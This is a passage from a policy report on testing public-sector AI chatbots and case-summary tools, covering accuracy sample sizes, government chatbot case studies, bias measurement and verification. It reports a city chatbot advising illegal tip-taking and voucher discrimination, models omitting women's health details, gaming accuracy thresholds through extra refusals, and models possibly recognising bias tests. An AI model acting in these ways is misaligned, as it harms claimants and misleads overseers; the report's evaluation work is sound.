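| 3 wrong out of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 6,000 to 85,000 |
| 15 wrong out of 500 | 1.7% to 4.9% | 17,000 to 49,000 |
| 30 wrong out of 1,000 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 20,000 to 43,000 |

A perfect score on a short test is also weak evidence of a low error rate. A chatbot that gets 1% of questions wrong has a 0.99 chance of getting each one right, so its chance of getting *n* in a row right is 0.99 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5% only at 299 questions. An agency therefore needs about 300 questions without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 to claim that it is under 0.1%.

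Short tests are unfair to good products too. Under the earlier rule for the drafting tool (at most eight mistakes on 500 claims, to show an error rate below 3%), a tool with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about one time in three. With the same standard of proof on 2,000 claims, it would pass more than 80% of the time, so a vendor with a good tool has reason to want the longer test.

Marking is the main cost, and having a language model mark the answers is one way to reduce it. The Government Digital Service does this alongside its human experts. But the marking model also makes mistakes. If it misses a third of the wrong answers, an error rate of 10% will look like about 7%, and adding more questions won't correct that. Experts still need to mark a sample of the same answers to find out how far to trust the model.

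### Errors that a random sample misses

These calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of what people ask. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it can miss a group of people for whom the chatbot is nearly always wrong.

Suppose one enquiry in 200 comes from someone who has just left prison, and the chatbot gets 80% of these questions wrong because special rules apply. In a million enquiries, 4,000 of these people get a wrong answer. A random test of 100 questions has a 61% chance of including none of these questions. A test of 500 will probably include two or three, and the chatbot may get two of them wrong, which adds 0.4 percentage points to an overall error rate whose margin of error is larger than that.

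The agency can fix this by deliberately adding questions. If it writes 50 about leaving prison, it will see around 40 errors, which are hard to miss. It can then weight those questions by how common they are in practice when it calculates the overall rate. This works only for situations someone has thought of, so the agency should ask caseworkers and advice charities which claims go wrong most often. None of the four sets of rules requires this.

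### What tests of government chatbots have found

GOV.UK Chat has had the most thorough testing of the chatbots discussed here. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes how experts compared answers with the retrieved pages at each stage, before the team invited 1,000 users to try the system. Nearly 70% of users in the late-2023 test found the answers useful, but the team acknowledged in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) that the answers did not reach the highest level of accuracy that the site demands. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for an accuracy test, because people who ask a question generally don't know the answer.

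The chatbot went through two further pilots before its official launch in May 2026. In the larger one, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and evaluators scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. In the other, 641 people used it in an app, and the team reviewed its answers to 1,338 questions. If the 90% figure comes from those 1,338, it is accurate to within about two percentage points. The marking was also strict, because an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers addressed part of the question.

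Outsiders soon found mistakes anyway. The chatbot told LITRG that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, but the tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* reports that the Times got an answer about childcare support that left out the £100,000 income threshold. These mistakes are consistent with the official accuracy figure of 90%, which means that one answer in ten is deficient. LITRG also found accuracy below 90% on tax, though it asked far fewer questions. Both findings could be right, because the official figure is an average across all topics.

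The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) compared answers from the tax agency's staff with answers from AI tools. Between February and May 2025, auditors telephoned the agency 167 times and asked up to five general questions per call. Agents accurately answered 17% of questions on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly.

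Charlie's widely reported score of two correct answers out of six is based on too few questions to measure its accuracy precisely. The 95% interval runs from 4% to 78%. The agency's own testing had found that Charlie met an accuracy threshold of 70%, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025). A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would get two or fewer out of six about 7% of the time, so the audit casts doubt on the agency's figure but doesn't refute it.

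Charlie was also not a language model at the time. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as rule-based. The agency replaced it with a generative version in November 2025, reported about 90% accuracy before release, and said it could not confirm the real-world figure without reviewing every interaction. The agency is wrong about this, because experts could mark a random sample of 1,000 conversations and estimate the figure to within about two percentage points.

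New York City's chatbot for small businesses, which the city launched in 2023 on Microsoft's Azure AI, is an older and cruder case. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY reported in March 2024 that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. As Futurism noted, it could correctly state the rules on reporting tips, so a tester who asked only about reporting would have found no error. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, the chatbot also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal rent vouchers.

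The city left the chatbot running and told users not to treat its answers as legal advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end it, citing its cost of around half a million dollars as an example of wasteful spending, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

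### The asylum summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who used the summaries with others who did not, in two eight-week phases during 2024. Specialists found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and their decisions appeared to be about as good as those of the other caseworkers.

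However, the specialists read every summary and removed the 9% before the caseworkers saw any. The finding on decision quality therefore applies to a safer process than the one now in use. The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, and nobody now checks each summary in advance, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by a digital rights organisation.

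Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 45, or 22%. They then gave 56 a second review and failed 30, which is 15% of the original sample, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the increase from the pilot's 9%, but the experts also used different criteria. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that a summary now fails if the reviewer finds it useless for getting to know the case or gives it a low score for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score there cannot fail it. The pilot counted missing information as a fault, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable.

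Open Rights Group complains that the experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries, given an estimated 70,000 cases. The objection is statistically weak, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on its share of the total. A sample of 203 is enough to show that the failure rate is well above 5%. But sampling identifies bad summaries only within the sample. If the failure rate was also about 15% among the rest, caseworkers received roughly 10,000 unfit summaries in four months that no expert had checked.

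The Home Office responds that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate the records, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department also says it regularly monitors performance and will publish updated evaluations. Caseworkers may well catch many of the errors, but they save 23 minutes per case by reading transcripts faster, which makes omissions harder to notice.

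### How long a test stays valid

A test result remains valid while the system, its documents and the kinds of questions people ask stay much the same, which for a public chatbot may be only a few months. GOV.UK Chat began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, and its developers built it so they could keep upgrading the model. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) describes a plan to expand the sources for the agency's generative chatbot from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, so a test on the original pages would not cover the added ones.

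The asylum tool's pilot ended in October 2024, 18 months before the full rollout. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the minister still relied on that pilot. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the written answer, reported how many cases the participants had logged in 2024. The Home Office has not published the tool's instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether it rolled out the same system it had piloted.

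When the agency runs the same questions through the old and new versions of a system, it should compare individual answers as well as totals. If both versions get 15 of 500 questions wrong, the error rate is the same, but the new version may have corrected ten old mistakes and made ten new ones, perhaps all about disability claims. The agency also needs some new questions each time, because a team that works with one set for long enough will improve the system on those questions and not necessarily on others.

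The US, EU and Canadian rules on modified systems help somewhat, because they give an agency or provider a reason to reassess a system when it replaces the model. Their weakness, shared by the seven-day notice in GSA's clause, is that someone has to decide whether a change is significant before testing it. That is hard to judge, because one extra line in the instructions can alter thousands of answers and a new model may change few that matter.

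A simpler rule would require the agency's questions to be rerun automatically after every change the agency knows about, and on a fixed schedule to catch changes it doesn't know about. Staff would then need to read only the answers that differ in substance. For 500 questions this might take a day or two, which is much less work than resolving disputes over whether a change is "significant".

### Whether the rules would have caught these failures

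The rules mostly would not have caught these failures, and in two cases they didn't apply. The US federal memos don't bind New York City, and Canada's directive doesn't cover its tax agency. A US federal agency could probably have launched a chatbot like New York's lawfully, because general advice to the public is unlikely to count as high-impact. Yet an employment lawyer asking twenty common questions would have had a good chance of finding the chatbot's wrong answer about tips in an afternoon. It would have been enough to require someone with the right knowledge to question the system before launch and fix any errors they found.

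The asylum pilot found the problem, and its researchers recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring accuracy closely afterwards. But no UK rule set a failure rate at which the Home Office had to stop. M-25-21 would not have stopped a US agency with the same result either, since an official there can sign off on the risk.

Charlie suggests that requiring agencies to choose an accuracy threshold is not enough. The chatbot met the tax agency's threshold, but that threshold was only 70%, which means nearly one answer in three can be wrong. An agency should therefore also have to explain publicly why its figure is acceptable for the people who will rely on the answers. The "appropriate level" in the American and European texts could support such a duty, but neither text states it explicitly.

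A better rule could still let the agency choose the error limit. It would require the agency to count harmful omissions as errors, report the answer rate beside the error rate, test enough cases that the whole 95% interval lies below the limit, and add extra questions on situations caseworkers know are difficult. GOV.UK Chat's developers already do several of these things, although no law on accuracy requires them. A department with less skill or patience is unlikely to do them voluntarily.

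### Gaming, and the comparison with people

A well-known disadvantage of fixed thresholds is that people aim for the threshold and neglect the service. With GOV.UK Chat's figures, for example, a developer could raise accuracy from 90% to about 95% by making the chatbot decline ten more of every 100 questions, if half of those would have been answered wrongly. But the number of right answers per 100 questions would fall from 79 to 74. Easier test questions and more lenient marking also raise the headline accuracy figure, and are harder for outsiders to see. Keeping the test questions secret and limiting refusals would prevent only some of this.

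The stronger objection to a fixed threshold is that the alternative to a chatbot is often a bad telephone service. In 2024–25, Canadians who chose to speak to a tax agent waited 31 minutes on average, and the agency diverted 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. If agents answer 17% of questions on individual taxes correctly, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would be a great improvement, and rejecting it for missing a 95% threshold would do harm.

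This argument is right in principle, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada listened to recordings of real calls and found that agents accurately answered 50% of general questions on individual taxes and 93% of questions about the caller's own account. Most real calls are about the caller's own account, which Charlie couldn't discuss. To compare fairly, an agency would need to ask the chatbot and its staff the same questions, and have the same experts mark the answers without knowing who gave them.

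Errors are also distributed differently. An agent who misunderstands the rule on student rent misleads the callers who reach that agent, and a second call may correct the mistake. A chatbot that gets the same rule wrong is likely to mislead most students who ask about it, but the agency can correct it for everybody at once, whereas retraining 4,000 agents takes months. This is a reason to look at which questions the chatbot gets wrong as well as how many.

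For the asylum summaries, the existing service is a caseworker with the full transcript and no summary, which is not a very high standard either. The Home Office's single figure for the quality of its asylum decisions was 52% in 2023/24, according to the newsletter *A quick one from me on the stats*. The 2024 pilot was sensibly designed for this comparison because it included a group working without the tool. The Home Office could repeat it now with unscreened summaries.

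## Whether the bias checks are strong enough

A tool can meet its accuracy limit and still treat some people worse than others. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and the benefits agency's drafting tool gets 2% of men's claims and 4% of women's claims wrong, its overall error rate is 3%, the same as if it got 3% of each group's claims wrong. Checks for bias are supposed to catch this, but official texts use "bias" for two different problems.

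Discriminatory bias means worse treatment or more errors for people of a particular sex, ethnicity or other group. Ideological bias means a slant in a model's answers towards a political or social view. A good result on one is little evidence about the other. A chatbot might describe two parties' housing policies fairly and still give worse advice to people who write in a minority dialect. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%, the lowest of six models, for treating opposing political views alike. But *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found only very small differences in how it treated aid applicants of different races and sexes.

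Which bias matters more depends on what the tool is used for. OMB says in a footnote to M-26-04 that neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The same is true of the drafting tool, which rarely needs to discuss politics but handles claims from every group in the district.

### Three ways to measure discrimination

The simplest measure is the difference in outcomes, which compares the share of each group that the tool recommends for approval. The agency can calculate it without knowing the correct decision in each case, but has to know who belongs to which group. The result is also hard to interpret, because one group may have a larger share of people who qualify.

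A second measure is the difference in error rates between groups. Among claimants who qualify, the agency compares how often the tool wrongly refuses people in each group. It should do the same for wrongful approvals. This is usually the better measure for benefits, but it depends on having reliable answers to check the tool against. If those answers come from senior caseworkers who have been too strict with one group for years, a tool that copies them will appear to make no errors.

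In a paired test, the agency changes only the name or sex in a file and checks whether the output changes. This is the easiest of the three tests to run because the agency doesn't need to know the correct outcome or any real claimant's ethnic group. However, it detects only the effect of the changed detail.

A tool generally can't satisfy every fairness measure at once. Suppose 60 of every 100 older claimants qualify for housing support, but only 40 of every 100 younger ones. A tool that made no errors for either group would still approve 60% of older claimants and 40% of younger ones. It could equalise those approval rates only by rejecting some claimants who qualify or approving some who don't.

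Equal error rates can also conflict with equally reliable approvals. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 10% of those who qualify and wrongly approves 10% of those who don't, in both groups. It then approves 58 older claimants, of whom 54 qualify (93%), and 42 younger ones, of whom 36 qualify (86%). Its approvals are less reliable for younger people even though its error rates are the same for both groups. Careful configuration can't remove this conflict as long as the tool makes mistakes and the groups qualify at different rates.

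### A thousand pairs of claims

Suppose the agency makes two versions of each of 1,000 closed claims, changing only the claimant's name, so that one has a name common in the ethnic majority and the other a name common in a minority. The drafting tool recommends approving 620 of the claims with majority names and 580 of those with minority names.

| | Approved with minority name | Refused with minority name |
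|---|---|---|
| **Approved with majority name** | 550 | 70 |
| **Refused with majority name** | 30 | 350 |

An agency could apply the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from employment selection. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. Here the ratio is 580 to 620, or 0.94, so the tool passes. It would still pass if it approved only 496 of the claims with minority names.

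The agency could instead use McNemar's test, which considers only the 100 pairs in which the two recommendations differ. If names made no difference, about half of those pairs should favour each set. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 16 or more about once in 16,000 tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 15.2 here and leads to the same conclusion.

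An official could therefore correctly report either that the tool meets a recognised fairness standard or that it discriminates based on people's names. None of the four sets of rules specifies which test to use.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the agency had compared 1,000 claims from one group with 1,000 different claims from the other and found the same totals, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and many analysts would report no significant difference.

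Both tests can mislead. The four-fifths rule is lenient when most people are approved. If a tool approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, although the tool refuses the second group four times as often. The rule also makes little sense for paired files, because the two sets of claims are identical and no consistent gap is legitimate. McNemar's test has the opposite fault of detecting very small gaps when the sample is large. With 24,024 pairs per model, Gao and colleagues could detect a gap of 0.61 percentage points in GPT-4o mini's hiring decisions.

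Reporting the size of the gap and its uncertainty is more useful. In the example, the gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 6. The tool would recommend about 400 fewer approvals for every 10,000 claimants with minority names.

Even this misses changes that cancel out. The tool changed its recommendation in 100 claims, not 40. If 50 pairs had favoured each set, the ratio would be 1 and McNemar's statistic zero, but one claimant in ten would still have received a different recommendation under another name. In practice, when Gao and colleagues changed the names, a small Llama model changed its decision in 15% of pairs, five times its net gap. Some changes may come from the model's randomness, so the agency should also run some files twice with the same name to see how often the recommendation changes.

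### What happened to women's care records

The most relevant study for public bodies that summarise case files is Rickman (2025), *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Rickman took written descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council's adult social care records and created a second version of each with the person's sex changed. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

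Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses in all the summaries, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out of women's summaries. An agency reviewer looking for false statements would pass a summary that said "health complications", because the phrase is true. A reviewer looking for omissions might also accept it unless they could compare it with the man's version.

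Rickman didn't test whether care managers made different decisions after reading the summaries. The records were no longer than 500 words, and both models date from 2024. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much care women lose or how current models behave, but it is good evidence that two models available at the same time can differ greatly on identical records, which is what a buyer needs to know. Yet under the US and EU rules, a summariser of this kind could be exempt from testing if an official reviews the underlying file.

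Choosing the measuring tool was also difficult. Rickman considered three programs that score how positive a text is, and rejected one because it gave different scores to records that were identical except for the person's sex. The other two programs' scores had a correlation of only 0.09. An agency that bought a ready-made bias checker could easily mistake the checker's bias for the language model's.

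### What newer audits add

The direction of bias in hiring can change quickly between models. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured those names, and several favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models tested for sex bias favoured women. An agency that checked only for harm to groups employers have traditionally disadvantaged would have missed these gaps. A bias result for an old model also doesn't reliably predict the result for its replacement, even one from the same developer.

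The format of a bias test may also affect its results. Lukk gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills and education, similar to those a benefits agency handles. The models scored minority applicants slightly higher when rating requests one at a time, but placed Asian applicants slightly lower when ranking requests side by side. When the models had to divide $10,000 among requests that differed only in the name, most split the money equally. When the applicants' circumstances also differed, the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the version where only the names differed as a test of bias.

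Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a gap after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They also cast doubt on Lukk's explanation. Models always ranked otherwise identical candidates equally, even when the only difference was a hobby, so a tie may show only that the model detected matching text. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

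Both studies suggest that large gaps between groups are uncommon in current models when a name is the only clue. They also give an agency good reason not to rely on one obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a known disparity in their results to check that their analysis would find it, a precaution any agency could copy. The analysis reliably found a large planted gap, but not gaps as small as the ones in dispute. A benefits agency whose analysis misses a planted gap of 4 percentage points shouldn't conclude from the same analysis that its tool is fair.

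The result of a bias check also depends on which claims the agency tests. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, had 11 models assign priorities to emergency calls that differed only in a detail such as a suspect's religious dress. Bias appeared mainly when it was unclear how serious the call was. If 900 of the agency's 1,000 test claims have an obvious outcome and names cause a gap of 20 percentage points among the other 100, the overall gap will be only 2 points. The agency should therefore add borderline claims, just as an accuracy test needs extra questions about rare situations. Guey and colleagues also found larger differences by sex in Mandarin and by race in English, so testing in one language may not be enough for a service that works in several.

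Name changes are of little use for testing the public chatbot, which usually doesn't know who is asking, so the way people write is a better clue. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors made the problem worse. The benefits agency could have people from different communities write the same question about rent in their own words, then compare how many in each community get a correct answer. However, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of open models for library enquiries, found no systematic difference by race or ethnicity, and the only difference by sex was in greetings, in one model and one setting.

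Making a tool more accurate can make it less fair, so an agency that improves its tool after a bias test has good reason to run the test again. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used real records of 471 homeless people to predict what kind of housing each would reach. Further training on past cases raised a Llama model's accuracy from 23% to 70%, but the largest gap between one group's rate of correct predictions and the overall rate grew from 11 to 21 percentage points. Adding summaries of outreach workers' notes reduced the gap to about 10 points at almost the same accuracy. These figures are very uncertain because the test set had only about 70 people, perhaps 14 of them women.

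The largest differences in Lukk's results came from the cause of a person's hardship, not from race or sex. Models gave people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves, such as by quitting a job. People with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, received another $691 less than that second group. A charity might defend this, but if the law bases housing support on income and rent, the reason for the hardship should make no difference. Comparing ethnic groups wouldn't reveal the problem, but a paired test easily could if the agency changed the reason instead of the name.

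### Measuring political slant

Developers also use paired or matched questions to measure ideological bias, but it is harder to decide what a fair answer looks like. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. One of OpenAI's own models scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is objective. It looks for five faults:

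- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

The most biased of the four models scored 0.138, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced the least neutral answers. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so this figure doesn't show how often its political answers are biased.

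Anthropic instead asks a model to help two opposing sides with the same task, such as writing a persuasive essay, and compares the answers. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the answers in each pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. Anthropic reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that two newer Claude models scored 95% and 96%, and that it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review.

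Each company wrote its own test and had its own model mark the answers. Anthropic checked the marking with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, while human markers agreed with each other on 85% in a similar exercise. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

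The published scores may not apply to the system an agency buys. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions it uses on its own website, and notes that customers who build on the model can configure it differently. A benefits chatbot should also behave differently from a general assistant. It should probably decline to write an essay either attacking or defending cuts to housing support, although a general test might count those refusals against it. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so an agency could adapt them to test its own configuration.

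How a test is set up can greatly change its result. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports the Washington Post's own test of several chatbots, which limited answers to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got a similar result for GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. The share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. It fell to 16% when the replication also left out questions about positions that few people in either party hold.

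The replication doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. Other models rated 67% of its answers to the remaining questions as at least slightly left of centre overall. The author's objection that hardly anyone asks for 30-word answers in simple language is fair for ChatGPT, but a government chatbot may well have instructions to be brief and use plain English. The Post's test conditions could therefore be closer to the benefits agency's configuration than the replication's.

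Test results also depend on the language and wording of the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave a popular political quiz to eight models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other conditions. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores depended heavily on how the questions were asked. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria and found that a model's neutrality changes with the language of the prompt. In M-26-04, OMB acknowledges that comparisons across languages will sometimes be necessary, but includes them only among the optional requests.

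### Whether neutrality is possible

Some researchers think no model could pass a perfect test of neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that any treatment of a political topic takes a position, and that declining to answer can also favour one side, usually the status quo. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. The US executive order is mostly about aim, whereas a test of a model's answers measures something closer to effect.

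This argument rules out perfect neutrality, but models can still be compared on how neutral they are. Both papers accept that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and the first proposes ways to approximate it, such as refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views, and being open about a slant. In a trial with nine models and 7,314 political questions, refusing was completely safe but not very useful, while presenting several views was fair but could overwhelm the reader. Refusing is workable for the benefits chatbot, because political debate isn't its job, but not for an assistant that helps officials prepare a policy paper.

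Another approach is to ask users whether a model's answers seem biased. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that people overwhelmingly perceive some popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change in the instructions can produce answers that more users trust. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to define fairness for everyone. However, an accurate answer about a controversial subject may look slanted to people who dislike it, so an agency that relied only on perceptions could make its chatbot less truthful.

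### Which rules require a comparison between groups

The table shows what each jurisdiction requires on discriminatory bias.

| Jurisdiction | Does anyone have to compare groups before launch? | Required measure or pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not under government-wide policy since OMB dropped its 2024 requirement; the Energy Department requires vendors to evaluate demographic bias | None |
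| European Union | In effect yes for high-risk systems, once the duties apply, because the provider must document accuracy for the groups concerned | None; the provider chooses |
| Canada | The department must test for unintended bias, but the directive doesn't list groups to compare | None |
| United Kingdom | The authority must take reasonable steps to check for bias under the equality duty, as *Bridges* shows | None |

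In the US, every federal contract for a language model has to address ideological neutrality, but an agency that uses one to help decide benefit claims doesn't have to check whether the model wrongly rejects more women's claims than men's.

The EU requirement is the most specific, but it concerns accuracy, so it mainly leads providers to compare error rates. A provider could meet it without running a paired test. Canada's wording covers any of the three measures, so a department could choose the one on which its system looks best.

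### Whether agencies have the data

To compare outcomes or error rates, an agency has to know which group each claimant belongs to. Claim files normally include age and sex but often don't include ethnic origin, religion or disability, although the London council in Rickman's study did record ethnicity.

The law generally allows agencies to use such data, with restrictions. Like the EU's Article 4a, UK data protection law allows organisations to use data on ethnicity and health to monitor equality of treatment, subject to conditions. A US agency that wants to survey claimants about their ethnic origin will usually need OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take months.

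A paired test avoids most of this difficulty because the agency invents the names. It also takes little work, because nobody has to mark the answers. So even an agency with no data on ethnicity has no good excuse for not testing the drafting tool at all.

The paired test can't fully replace the other two. A name is a weak sign of ethnic origin and may also suggest social class. Some files also can't sensibly be changed. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or conditions specific to one sex, because the altered version would not have described a comparable situation. Women may be most at risk of unfair treatment in claims like these, and the agency can examine them only by checking how often the tool makes mistakes on real claims.

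### Whether the rules should prescribe a measure

The main argument against prescribing a measure is that any single one would be wrong for many uses. Equal approval rates across age groups would be a poor target for disability benefits, because disability is more common among older people. Error rates are hard to define for a summary that is true but vague, and swapping names is irrelevant to a chatbot that never sees a name. Prescribing a test would also let developers train their models to pass it. If every vendor knew that agencies would swap the same list of names, developers could train their models to ignore those names but not other signs of ethnic origin.

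As with accuracy, this is a good reason not to impose one metric or pass mark on everyone, but a rule can still require a calculation. New York City's Local Law 144, which *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites as an example of new regulation, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors must compare selection rates between groups, but the law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach.

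A similar rule for public bodies could require a paired test for any tool that reads a person's file and recommends an outcome, with a comparison of error rates wherever the agency has the data. For chatbots and summarisers, the agency would choose a suitable comparison and explain its choice before running the test. It would then publish the counts as well as its conclusion. With the four numbers from the example (550, 70, 30 and 350), a claimant's lawyer could calculate the approval ratio, McNemar's statistic and the number of recommendations that changed, regardless of which one the agency reported.

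## Who verifies the results, and what the record shows

A claimant's lawyer who recalculates a result from published counts still has to trust that the agency ran the test and marked the answers correctly. Someone with no stake in the launch could check both by running the same claims through the tool again. The four sets of rules give many people a role in examining the evidence, but require hardly any of them to repeat the test.

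### Independence and access

The table lists the possible verifiers, roughly from the least independent to the most.

| Verifier | Who chooses it | What it can examine | Must it run tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (in the EU, the provider) | Nobody; it checks its own product | Its own system, but not always the model underneath | In the EU, yes, for high-risk systems |
| Buying agency | Nobody; it checks its own purchase | Its claim files, and the system as far as the contract allows | In the US and Canada, yes, for uses the rules cover |
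| Reviewer inside a US agency | The agency | The impact assessment | No |
| Canadian peer reviewer | The department | The documents, and the system where possible | No |
| EU notified body | Usually the provider | Technical documents and, where relevant, datasets | Yes, if the provider's own tests are inadequate |
| EU market surveillance authority | The member state | Documents and datasets; source code in limited cases | No, but it can |
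| Government auditor | Neither the vendor nor the programme office | The agency's records | No |
| Court | Neither party to the case | The evidence the parties bring | No |

People who are more independent of the vendor tend to have less access to the system they are checking. The vendor can run the drafting tool as often as it likes, but it wants to sell it. A judge with no interest in the sale sees only the evidence the two sides present, often years after the launch.

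The American internal reviewer is less independent than the name suggests. In M-25-21, OMB makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for setting up the independent review of high-impact uses, but also for "championing" the agency's AI goals and promoting adoption. A conscientious officer can do both jobs, but a reviewer who finds a serious gap in the benefits agency's assessment has to report it through a process run by someone whose success depends partly on getting AI into use.

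The EU's notified bodies have the strongest duty to test. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself. However, the provider normally chooses the body. Tools for benefits or asylum decisions don't need a notified body, so market surveillance authorities are the fallback. Those authorities can demand documents and data and test a system, but they don't have to test any particular benefits tool.

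Auditors depend on agencies to hand over records, and they don't always get them. GAO spent 18 months examining how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting team, handled data at six agencies. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that four of them provided incomplete information and that the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. That audit concerned data security, but an auditor who wanted the benefits agency's test results would need the same cooperation.

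None of the four jurisdictions requires anyone outside the agency and its vendor to rerun the 500 closed claims before caseworkers start using the drafts.

### What an outsider can't learn from queries

Most outside verifiers who test a closed model can only send it questions and read the answers. They can count wrong recommendations this way, but they can't prove that they tested the version claimants will get, because the developer hosts the model and verifiers see only the version name that the service reports.

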